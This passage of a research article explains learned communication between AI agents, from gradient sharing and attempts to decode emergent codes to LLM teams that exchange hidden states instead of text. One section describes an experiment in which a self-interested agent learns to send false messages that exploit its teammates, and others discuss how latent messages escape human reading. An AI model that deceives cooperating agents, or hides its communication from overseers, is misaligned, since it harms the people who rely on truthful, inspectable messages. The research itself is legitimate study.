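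According to one lemma, the weights behind an agent's messages "receive almost all gradients" from the other agents' losses. In the proof, a message from agent i enters the calculation of an agent d links away after d − 1 steps, and from then on that agent's errors can pass back to i. In a 5 × 5 grid of traffic lights, opposite corners are eight links apart, so even between them only the first seven steps of a 120-step training batch are lost. "Almost all" refers to the share of the other agents' training signal that reaches the sender. The sender's own loss also updates these weights, but in this grid 24 of the 25 losses that train a light's messages come from other lights.

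Chu and colleagues describe the connected agents as a "single meta-DNN", or one deep neural network, during training, but they describe execution as fully decentralised. Each trained agent repeatedly measures its surroundings, sends a message, waits a fixed time for its neighbours' messages and acts.

In NeurComm, an agent can learn from other agents' losses without harming its own interests, because the agents share their rewards. A setting α controls how much distant rewards count. At α = 1 every agent learns from the whole team's reward, and at α = 0 only from its own. At α = 0.9, a reward eight links away counts for 43% of its value. NeurComm did best with α = 1 in all four simulated tasks, whereas independent learners without messages did best with 0.8 or 0.9 in three of them. According to Chu and colleagues, this is because agents with only local information find it hard to predict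 the whole team's return.

A rival's loss is another matter. Suppose that A is near and that w = 0.5 and v = 1, so B brakes with the force of 1 that suits B. A would prefer B to brake with a force of 2. B's loss is (y − 1)², and A's is (y − 2)². With B's weight fixed, the possible gradients for A's weight are:

- from B's loss, 2 × (1 − 1) × 1 × 2 = 0, so A keeps sending the message that suits B
- from A's own loss, 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 × 2 = −4, so A raises w and exaggerates, until w = 1 and B brakes with a force of 2

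If the program added the two losses, w would settle at 0.75 and the force at 1.5, which neither car prefers. Learning from the receiver's loss trains the sender to serve the receiver, so a purely self-interested sender has no reason to do it.

Such a sender can still use a derivative through the receiver's network. Both calculations contain the factor v, which describes how B responds to a message. A can combine v with its own loss to find the message that moves B in A's favor, though a rival manufacturer would probably not reveal v.

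### One member retrained for itself

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a sender in this way. They first trained a cooperative team with a differentiable channel in a simulated grid world. They then froze the team's weights, replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained the newcomer to maximise only its own reward. The gradient for its weights θₙ is

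E[ Aₙ × Σⱼ ∂/∂θₙ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) ]

where Aₙ measures how much better the newcomer did than expected, and z stands for all the agents' observations. The sum includes every agent's action, because the newcomer's messages affect them all, but only the newcomer's own reward enters. As in the car example, the gradient passes through the other agents' networks without using their losses.

The researchers used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents earn rewards for visiting cells that no agent has visited before. In the split version, only cells in one half of the map count. In path planning, 16 agents earn rewards for each step they spend at their assigned goals, and they can block each other. The table shows the average return per agent, and "team" means the cooperative agents.

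| Situation | Coverage, team | Coverage, newcomer | Split coverage, team | Split coverage, newcomer | Path planning, team | Path planning, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | – | 52.9 | – | 29.1 | – |
| Newcomer can't send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| Newcomer can send messages | 45.6 | 103.7 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 8.9 | 37.7 |
| Team retrained with the newcomer | 60.8 | 32.9 | 50.8 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

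Access to the channel more than doubled the newcomer's average return in every task, although its path-planning results varied widely. The researchers decoded the messages and found that the team's were truthful and the newcomer's were false. In the coverage tasks, the false messages mainly redistributed the reward. The average returns of all six agents added up to about 339 without the newcomer's messages and 332 with them, and to about 265 either way in the split version. In path planning, the total for all 16 agents fell from about 438 to 171, because the newcomer gained about 20 while the others together lost far more.

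A member of a jointly trained team can therefore acquire its own objective and keep using the same channel, even if it was once part of a single network. The others were vulnerable because joint training had taught them to rely on messages from senders trained for the team's benefit, and with frozen weights they couldn't learn to distrust a sender.

Once the team could learn again, it recovered most of its losses, and the newcomer earned less than it had when it sent no messages. This agrees with the theory of cheap talk, which covers messages that are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that when interests diverge, senders may mislead, which gives receivers less reason to listen. In a negotiation experiment they describe, self-interested agents coordinated only through their formal offers, while agents rewarded for their joint total also learned to use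 messages. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for teams already in use, in which agents judge a neighbour by the actions they have seen it take.

Blumenkamp and Prorok only left the other agents' rewards out of the newcomer's training, and never rewarded it for deceiving anyone. In a further test, when physical barriers kept the agents from competing for the same cells, the newcomer's messages made no difference to performance.

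## Whether the messages can be understood

An engineer may want to read a trained team's messages to find out why it made a mistake, but this is often impossible when the messages are learned. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither people nor agents from outside a team can usually interpret the language the team has learned. Critics argue that this is because training changes a message only to lower the receiver's loss. It doesn't reward messages for having a meaning that a person could name, so a team may coordinate well in ways that no observer can follow.

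The two pairs of cars had radio codes that didn't match, yet each pair braked correctly on its own. Larger networks can also perform equally well with different codes. Suppose a sender's last layer produces a message z, and the receiver's first layer multiplies it by a matrix C. If the sender transmits Mz instead, for any invertible matrix M, and the receiver multiplies by CM⁻¹, the result is still Cz. Every action and every loss stays the same, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor a readable code over an unreadable one.

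If agents use an unfamiliar code for familiar content, an observer can compile a dictionary by recording enough messages and the situations in which they were sent. Messages are harder to understand when the content itself is unfamiliar. For example, a car might send a weighted sum of its speed, its distance from the junction and a message it received a moment earlier. That number could be exactly what the receiver needs, even though no language has a word for it.

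We can also ask three separate questions about a message: whether it carries information about its sender, whether the receiver uses it, and whether a person can say what it means. The answer to all three is yes when A honks near the junction and B waits. But B could ignore a horn that A sounds reliably near the junction, or react to one that A sounds at random.

### What researchers could read in CommNet and DIAL

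To look for meaning in the messages at their traffic junction, Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded each car's hidden state h, which the car broadcasts, and the vector Ch, which the broadcast contributes to the other cars' next hidden states. The hidden states varied widely. Most of the Ch vectors were close to zero, and others fell into distinct clusters.

The researchers interpret the near-zero vectors as silence. They suggest that cars may learn to stay silent because a shared channel is unintelligible when everyone talks at once. But the cars still broadcast their full hidden states at every step. The silence appears only when the receivers multiply by C, so an observer who saw only the broadcasts would miss it.

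To interpret the clusters, Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded vectors and positions whenever one braked. Cars consistently sent the vectors in three clusters from particular places on the grid. These vectors correlated strongly with braking by the other car, at places where braking helps to avoid a collision. Each of the four approach roads had one spot where the cars' signal was strongest, and cars coming from the left never yielded to the others. An observer could therefore reconstruct something like a right-of-way rule.

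Foerster and colleagues could read DIAL's messages more completely. They sampled 1,000 episodes of the riddle with three prisoners and extracted a decision tree that describes an optimal strategy. After the second day, a prisoner entering the room needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have been there before, since the third would have ended the game. The switch is on if the number is one and off if it is two. In the multi-step digit game, they recorded the four bits an agent sent, one per step, for each of the ten digits. These 40 entries showed that the agents had learned a binary code.

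In *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016), Jorge, Kågebäck and Gustavsson extended DIAL from single bits to larger sets of distinct messages, more like separate words. They report that this improved performance and made the messages easier to interpret. Passing gradients between agents therefore doesn't necessarily make their messages unreadable.

However, all these tasks are small. The junction is a 14 × 14 grid where each car follows one of three routes and can only advance or brake. In each task, the researchers already knew which few facts were worth sending, such as a position, a digit or a count of prisoners. The two-car runs show what one sender contributes, but a car in full traffic receives the average of messages from up to nine others, and the researchers did not decode these averages.

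### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to automate interpretation in *Translating Neuralese*. They use "neuralese" to mean the continuous messages of agents like CommNet's and DIAL's. Their method builds a dictionary between message vectors and short human phrases.

Machine translation usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for English and neuralese, the vectors that agents send each other. People and agents may also follow different strategies in the same game, so what a person says in a given situation may not match what an agent sends. Andreas and colleagues therefore compare messages by their effect on a listener. They treat a vector and a phrase as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

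Let xₐ be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. After message z, Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief about the speaker:

p(xₐ | z, x_b) = p(z | xₐ) p(xₐ, x_b) / Σ p(z | xₐ′) p(xₐ′, x_b)

The sum runs over every situation xₐ′ the speaker might be in. For agents, the probability p(z | xₐ) comes from their policy, and for people it comes from a model fitted to records of human play. The method measures the difference between two beliefs p and p′ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), which is zero if they are identical. It averages the divergence over situations in which both messages are likely, and translates each vector into the phrase with the smallest average divergence.

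In an invented example, a car is equally likely to be far from the junction, near it or in it. An agent sends a certain vector whenever the car is near or in the junction. People choose between two phrases with the probabilities in the table.

| | Far | Near | In the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person says "moving" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a person says "at the junction" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
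| Belief after the agent's vector | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief after "moving" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Belief after "at the junction" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the situations where the agent sends its vector, people say "moving" 60% of the time and "at the junction" only 25% of the time. A translator that picked the most common phrase would choose "moving", which gives the listener very little information. The divergence in beliefs is 0.51 for "moving" and 0.02 for "at the junction", so a translator that matched beliefs would choose "at the junction", the more informative phrase.

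Andreas and colleagues rejected matching messages by the actions they cause, because this can require false translations. In their example, one language has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but wrongly believe that the shape has few sides. "Many" is the better translation for someone who wants to understand the agents.

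The researchers proved that matching beliefs also limits how much reward a team loses. Their proof covers a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, in which the listener takes the best action given its beliefs. If the divergence is at most D, the expected reward is at most √(2D) lower than if both players shared a language. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 0.2. The bound is uninformative for divergences of 0.5 or more, because it then allows a loss of 1, the largest possible in this game.

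The researchers tested the method on three games. In the first, a speaker has to indicate one of two colours, and in the second, one of two photographs of birds. In the third, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. Pairs of online workers played nearly 400 rounds of the driving game and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. To score translations automatically, the researchers built a simulated human listener, which agreed with people's judgments 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games.

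With colours and birds, translating by matching beliefs worked better than picking the most common phrase, whether the agent was speaking or listening. The simulated listener identified colours slightly better from translated neuralese than from human messages, which suggests the agents had found a better way to describe colours.

The driving results were much weaker. The simulated listener correctly identified which of two situations a translated message came from 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents that received translated human messages were right 61% of the time. Without translation, the scores were 77% between people and 85% between agents. So a person reading translations of the cars' messages would do little better than guessing.

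Translation also added little to the cars' performance. When an agent drove alongside a recording of a human player, the pair completed 67% of games with belief-based translations and 64% with random ones. The average reward was 1.54 with belief-based translations and 1.35 with random ones, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own code. Because the recorded player couldn't react to messages, this test covers only translation from English into neuralese.

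### Messages that nobody uses

A good translation shows what a message reveals about its sender, but not whether the message changes the receiver's behavior. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, and positive listening if another agent's message changes its behavior.

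Lowe and colleagues found a case of signalling without listening. Two agents whose interests only partly agree play a game, learning by REINFORCE. In each round, they see a new random table of their rewards for each combination of actions, exchange discrete messages, and then each choose one of two, four or eight actions.

The researchers measured speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is zero if an observer can learn nothing about the action from the message. The agents seemed to announce what they would do, and the table below shows that they did so just as consistently when the program replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, which made communication impossible.

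| Version of the experiment | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The cause was the layers shared by each agent's action and message outputs. These layers learn to sort situations by the action they call for, so even an untrained message output tends to produce different symbols for different actions. When actions and messages had separate networks, the pattern almost disappeared.

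Speaker consistency can also be zero when communication works perfectly. In the junction example, A always goes, so its honks carry no information about its own action, but B uses them to decide when to wait.

Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication to detect listening. To calculate it, a program holds the situation fixed, changes only the message and computes how the receiver's action probabilities change. If B is near, it waits when it hears a honk and goes when it hears nothing. If the program tries both messages equally often, the influence is one bit. If B is far, it goes whether or not it hears a honk, so the influence is zero. In the researchers' own games, the measure was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of rounds with two actions and 99.9% of rounds with eight, so the messages had almost no effect.

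A simpler test is to switch off the channel in a trained team and see whether performance drops. Lowe and colleagues warn that a drop is weak evidence of communication, because neural networks often fail when their inputs differ from those in training. Suppose A sends 1 whatever it observes, and B has learned to brake with a force equal to the message. The message carries no information, but if a tester sets it to 0, B stops braking. Lazaridou and Baroni also caution that the channel's extra capacity may have helped the agents learn even if they never used it to communicate.

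Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing teams trained from the start with and without a channel. The CommNet and DIAL papers both made this comparison, and it gives good evidence that their agents used the messages. Evidence of signalling alone would be almost worthless for CommNet, because hidden states depend on observations whether or not other agents use them. The clusters at the traffic junction are only correlations, since the researchers didn't alter a car's message to see whether the other car would still brake. Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment with a self-interested newcomer comes closer to such a test, because the newcomer's false messages changed how its teammates fared.

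### Discrete codes can be opaque too

Lazaridou and Baroni think discrete messages not only keep agents separate but also give designers a way to connect an agent's code to human language, which is made of discrete units too. But Baroni had already helped to show that the symbols may not stand for anything a person would recognise.

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeats a game introduced in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016). A sender and a receiver each get two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver picks a photograph. In the easier version, both agents see the same two photographs. In the harder one, they see different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which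 should encourage them to name the objects. The agents learn by REINFORCE, so no gradient passes between them.

After training, the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

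Noise contains no objects, so the symbols can't have been names for objects. When the researchers swapped the target within a pair of noise inputs, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that a symbol expressed a comparison between the two inputs. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, agents could solve the game with as few as two symbols by comparing, for example, the brightness of one patch in each picture.

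Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the agents represented the photographs internally. They measured how similar each agent's representations of every pair of photographs were, then correlated these similarities with the other agent's and with those in the original image features. In the easier version, training brought the agents' representations closer to each other but further from what people would see. After successful training, the correlation was 0.98 between sender and receiver, but only 0.33 between each agent and the image features. For example, the sender represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical.

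The agents received features from a network that already recognised objects, rather than raw photographs. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that experiments of this kind show how a code relates to those features, not how agents learn to see. The game was also easy to solve without names. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) studies a harder game, in which the receiver must find the target among 128 images, and looks for conditions that encourage messages about what the images show.

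Other discrete codes are partly readable. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that referred to a pizza as "5261 2250 5211", where the first number stood for food and the second for baked food. They also describe agents that passed on information through the number of turns they took, regardless of which symbols they sent, so an observer who studied only the symbols would miss it.

These results are evidence against treating opacity as a sign that a team is one network. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents developed an obscure code even though no gradients passed between them. Foerster and colleagues, whose agents did share gradients, could write out the code their agents used. Whether a code can be understood seems to depend more on what the agents had to communicate than on the type of channel.

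### Tying messages to human language

The most direct remedy is to teach agents human words while they learn the task. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, the sender alternated between playing the photograph game and learning the usual names of objects. The agents still reached full coordination after 10,000 training trials, half of which were rounds of the game, and many of their symbols could now be read as ordinary labels. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, people could generally interpret even the symbols for objects that the sender had never learned to name, though some meanings shifted. For instance, the agents might use the word for dolphin to refer to the sea.

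Such shifts can become a serious problem when task rewards continue to change the agents' language, which researchers call language drift. Lazaridou and Baroni give the example of agents that start with good English and come to use "Mike has a hat" to mean that Mike has a yellow hat. A person reading the sentence would not know that the hat is yellow. Even when messages are readable, researchers therefore still need to test how the receiver responds to them.

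Li and colleagues keep messages continuous but train them to resemble human language. During training, an extra loss reduces the distance between an agent's message and a vector that represents a verbal description of what the agent observes. An observer can then interpret a message by looking up the description with the nearest vector, which wouldn't be possible with an arbitrary code. Li and colleagues report that the resulting protocols also worked with unfamiliar teammates and in new situations.

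*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods still produce codes that are hard to interpret and may contain useless information. The agents in this paper send words instead. In a game where predators hunt prey on a grid, they use words such as "North", "East" and "Center" to say where they see prey. A hand-written program called an oracle supplies the correct description of each observation, and the agents learn to produce it. They also learn to represent descriptions and the matching observations by similar vectors, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains their actions.

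The researchers report that the language-trained agents performed better on several tasks than three kinds of agents that developed their own continuous messages. One kind learned only through a differentiable channel, another also had to encode its observations as Lin and colleagues' agents do, and the third used Li and colleagues' method. The language-trained agents also worked better with new partners. This agrees with what the theorems on free communication imply about plain reports.

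Somebody has to design a language for each task, decide which facts matter and write an oracle that can describe them. This preparation gives the agents help that a team with only a differentiable channel doesn't get, so the higher rewards can't all be credited to the words themselves. The agents would also have no words for a fact that the designer had overlooked, even if the best strategy depended on it.

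Researchers disagree about whether making messages readable must make them longer or reduce performance. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* describes a "fundamental trilemma" between performance, short messages and readability. Its proposed solution compresses messages into discrete symbols with an autoencoder and uses data from a large language model to match the symbols to human concepts. *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022) trains agents, without human words, to send similar messages within one episode and different ones across episodes. This can help separate learners agree on a code, but it doesn't show an observer what the messages mean.

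In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) focus on the agents that receive messages. They first train an encoder on messages written by agents that run on large language models, to turn free English sentences into short vectors. They then train reinforcement-learning agents to act on those vectors, which avoids the delay of running a language model at every step. In two simulated environments, the agents performed better with communication than without it, and they could interpret messages with wording they had never encountered. An observer can read every message these agents receive, but the policy acts on a vector, which is again a learned code.

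## Language-model teams that exchange hidden states

Teams of large language models usually exchange text, which people can read. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups replaced the text with the models' hidden states, which serve as continuous messages like those between CommNet's agents. In some of these teams, error gradients also pass from one model to another during training. Teams that exchange hidden states are usually faster than teams that exchange text, but people can read less of their communication.

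### Why text is a bottleneck

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers to produce hidden states. From the last hidden state, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A second model that reads the text has to start again from the embeddings.

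Suppose a model planning a proof gives the word "factor" a probability of 0.55 and "substitute" 0.40. It writes "factor", and the next model gets no sign that "substitute" was nearly as likely. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a token can carry about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. These figures measure capacity, so they don't show how much of a hidden state would help the receiver.

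Choosing a token stops gradients, just as choosing between a honk and silence does. Lazaridou and Baroni value this discrete bottleneck because it keeps agents separate. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) treat it as an obstacle in *Language Model Networks* because it prevents a team from learning its messages directly from errors in the final answer.

Engineers can avoid the bottleneck by passing hidden states or an attention cache between models. As a model reads, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, and these make up the cache. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. A model that receives another model's cache can use what that model computed without reading any text.

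### Passing a cache without joint training

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a team called LatentMAS that needs no training. In its sequential version, four agents work in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its own instructions.
2. Instead of writing, it feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were the next token's embedding. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, at most 80.
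3. The critic places the planner's whole cache in front of its own and continues in the same way, and so does the refiner after it.
4. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer, which is the only text the team produces.

Hidden states from the last layer differ statistically from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues correct for this with a fixed matrix, which they calculate from the model's own input and output tables.

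In LatentMAS, an agent that receives a cache provably computes the same outputs as it would if it processed its predecessor's outputs directly. The proof assumes that the same model produced the cache. A sequential LatentMAS team therefore works much like one model reading a single long input whose instructions change three times.

Zou and colleagues calculate that a text would need at least d × log 3 / log V tokens to carry everything that one hidden state can, where d is the number of values in the hidden state and V is the vocabulary size. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, this is about 377 tokens. The calculation assumes that a hidden state combines d independent features, each positive, negative or absent. The result is a limit on what a hidden state could carry under that assumption, and nobody measured how much real messages carry.

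Two different models can't share a cache directly because they store different vectors. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) therefore train a converter called a fuser. Both models process the same question. At each layer, the fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache, and a gate determines whether that layer uses the addition. Training adjusts the fuser to reduce errors in the receiver's answer and keeps both models' weights fixed. The fuser serves the same purpose as the adapter that let vehicles use features from unfamiliar networks.

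A preliminary experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that a cache can reflect text whose own entries have been deleted. A model that read only the question answered 58.4% of a test set correctly. When the model read worked examples before the question and the program then deleted the examples' part of the cache, accuracy rose to 62.3%. The remaining cache covered only the words of the question, but the examples had changed how the model represented those words.

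### Training the receiver, then the sender

In Du and colleagues' Interlat system, one model plans and another carries out the plan in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The planner writes its plan as text, and the program records the last-layer hidden state for each token. An adapter adjusts these hidden states, and the program inserts them into the second model's input in place of the written plan.

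Du and colleagues first train the receiver and the adapter while keeping the planner fixed. The loss has three parts. The first rewards correct actions, and the second rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. The third keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make after reading the plan as text. To make learning easier, they replace a varying share of each message with the embeddings of the plan's words. Success on familiar kinds of tasks fell from 70.5% to 33.1% without this step, and to 4.1% without the adapter.

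A second stage freezes the receiver and trains a new sender to produce between 8 and 128 vectors instead of words. The receiver's errors pass back through its frozen network and adjust the sender's weights. This is a cross-agent gradient, as in DIAL, but the models are trained one at a time rather than simultaneously.

The table gives success rates in per cent for receivers based on Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows use full-length messages or their replacements.

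| What the receiver gets | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| The plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| Hidden states from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| No message, after fine-tuning on written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |

A message from the wrong task was no better than no message, which is good evidence that the receiver uses the message's content. The benefit over text is less certain. A single model trained on written plans came within half a point of Interlat on unfamiliar tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the single model scored 38.4% overall and Interlat scored 36.9%, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

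Du and colleagues also trained a receiver from the Llama family on messages from a Qwen model. The receiver succeeded in 71.0% of familiar tasks and 71.4% of unfamiliar ones, about the same as with messages from a Llama sender. So the two models can have different weights and designs, but the receiver needs training on its partner's messages.

### Training the whole network

Wu and colleagues train every model and connection together. They describe a language model as an embedding step E, a stack of layers T and a decoding step D that turns vectors back into tokens. When model 1 sends text to model 2, the calculation runs in this order:

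E₁ → T₁ → D₁ → E₂ → T₂ → D₂

Their system, LMNet, removes the two steps in the middle and puts a small trainable connection e in their place:

E₁ → T₁ → e → T₂ → D₂

The main version contains 14 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in five layers of 1, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Each copy receives the sum of the messages from the layer before it. As in CommNet, the copies share weights, but each of the 40 connections has its own, so copies in the same layer receive different inputs and can learn different tasks. Training adjusts the connections first and then all the weights, using only errors in the final text.

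LMNet scored 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 38.8% on MATH, compared with 44.3% and 19.5% for the original small model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one copy on the same data gave 44.6% and 12.4%. Running the original model 16 times and taking the most common answer, which used a similar amount of computation to LMNet, gave 46.0% and 19.0%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single model with about a third more parameters than LMNet, scored higher on MMLU (60.9%) but lower on MATH (35.0%).

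Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to additional computation, in which each copy has learned some function, and don't claim that the copies hold anything like a conversation. They describe LMNet as a network of language-model modules. Sukhbaatar and colleagues described CommNet in the same way.

### Whether gradients cross between DiffMAS's agents

In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add training to a team like LatentMAS. Their system is called DiffMAS. Its planner, critic and refiner each append a segment to a growing cache, and its solver writes an answer after receiving the whole cache. Training compares this answer with a correct one and adjusts only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen underlying model. Yu and colleagues describe the whole process as "a single differentiable computation".

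They prefer a growing cache to a message that each agent overwrites, because repeated overwriting can weaken gradients. If each of four stages at least halved the gradient, the first stage's message would receive at most an eighth of the gradient that reaches the last. When agents append segments to the cache, every segment reaches the solver directly, so the channel doesn't cause this loss. But the proof gives only an upper limit on each segment's gradient, so it doesn't guarantee that an early agent receives a useful one.

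The paper gives two accounts of what training changes. According to the method section, gradients pass through every stage, and according to an appendix, the model learns both how earlier agents encode information and how later agents interpret it. But according to the caption of the overview diagram, the earlier agents build the cache "without gradient updates", and training changes only the final agent's adapter.

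Parameter sharing could partly reconcile the two accounts. If all four agents use the same adapter, training the solver also changes the planner, even if no derivative passes back through the cache. The planner's messages would then change as a side effect, but nothing would train them to be useful to the solver. If only the solver uses the adapter, the earlier agents don't learn.

DiffMAS belongs with CommNet and DIAL according to its equations, but the experiments don't establish that its agents learned through gradients passed between them. LatentMAS involves no training, so an advantage over it could come from a better solver. Yu and colleagues also compare DiffMAS with StitchMAS, a trained team whose agents produce their caches independently before the program joins them. StitchMAS did worse, but its agents couldn't build on each other's work, and its cache segments lacked consistent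 positions. A more direct test would block only the gradient between agents and leave the rest of DiffMAS unchanged.

### What the mathematics scores show

The most striking result for DiffMAS is on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Yu and colleagues report with Qwen3-8B on this and three other tests. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

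| Team | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 50.0 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 83.6 |
| Text team | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 84.2 |
| Text team after fine-tuning | 76.7 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 81.2 |
| LatentMAS | 56.7 | 53.3 | 45.5 | 85.8 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 85.8 |
| DiffMAS | 76.7 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 85.8 |

The AIME test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. DiffMAS solved 23 problems, LatentMAS solved 17, and the single model and the text team solved 15 each. A score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. For example, Zou and colleagues report 53.3% for their own text team with the same model, which is one problem more than in this table.

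The fine-tuned text team also solved 23 problems, so the AIME 2024 result doesn't show an advantage for hidden states. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that learning the task could explain the whole gain there. Their better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, where DiffMAS answered 13 more questions correctly than the fine-tuned text team. That comparison is still inexact, because the text team's model was trained as a single agent, while DiffMAS was trained with its agents connected.

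There was also very little training. For mathematics and science, the program went once through 210 problems and combined 64 batches for each update, so it updated the adapter at most four times. That could be enough to adjust how the model uses an unfamiliar kind of input, but it seems less likely that the agents developed a new code in that time.

Yu and colleagues attribute Cache-to-Cache's score of zero to the fuser's training data, which contained general instructions rather than long derivations. Caches may therefore still be able to carry mathematics between models. Fu and colleagues had tested Cache-to-Cache on other benchmarks, with at most 64 tokens for a multiple-choice answer. It did as well as DiffMAS on OpenBookQA, one of the benchmarks they had used.

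Gains for DiffMAS also varied by model. With Ministral-3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% for the single model to 73.3%. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, it rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, a difference of one problem. That model's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 50.0%.

### Several agents or several prompts

The four agents in DiffMAS are the same frozen model with a different set of instructions for each. Each agent reads the full question, so none has a private observation. The planner, critic and refiner only add to the cache, and the solver produces the answer. The first three therefore resemble the sentences in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' reading task more than they resemble agents.

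At the junction, A's message gave B information that B could not see. In DiffMAS, however, the solver already has the question and the same knowledge as the planner, so a message can't give it new facts about the problem. It can only save the solver some work or direct its attention. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation for LMNet, that a team does better because it computes more before it answers.

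Yu and colleagues tested the importance of each role by replacing agents' latent steps with zeros during training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 70.0% whichever agent they removed, two problems fewer than with the full team. They take the equal losses as a sign that every agent's work remains available to the solver. But one column of their results is headed "No planner & critic". If both were missing, removing two agents lowered accuracy no more than removing one. A loss of two problems could also easily be due to chance, so the roles may contribute very little.

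The number of latent steps mattered more, though accuracy didn't rise steadily with it. Accuracy was 50.0% with no steps, 76.7% with 10, 63.3% with 40 and 73.3% with 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that longer messages add redundant information, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy rose again at 100 steps.

Other designs more plausibly contain several agents. In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same question, but their weights differ, so the sender may have information that the receiver lacks. In Interlat, the receiver acts in the household and observes the results, while the planner only sends a message at the start. Even so, the members of each team work towards one answer or completed task, and none has an incentive to hide information from the others.

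These cases show that a team can be "one model" in one of the three senses but not in another. Whether gradients pass between models is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a team contains. LatentMAS runs almost exactly as a single model would, although no gradient passes between its agents. Interlat's short messages do depend on a cross-agent gradient, but its sender and receiver can have different weights and jobs.

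### The cost of writing messages

Latent communication is much faster than communication in text. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, Zou and colleagues report that a sequential text team took 2,808 seconds per run, while LatentMAS took 688 and produced less than a quarter as many tokens. A single model was faster than both, at 421 seconds. Across all their tests, LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as text teams and was slightly more accurate on average.

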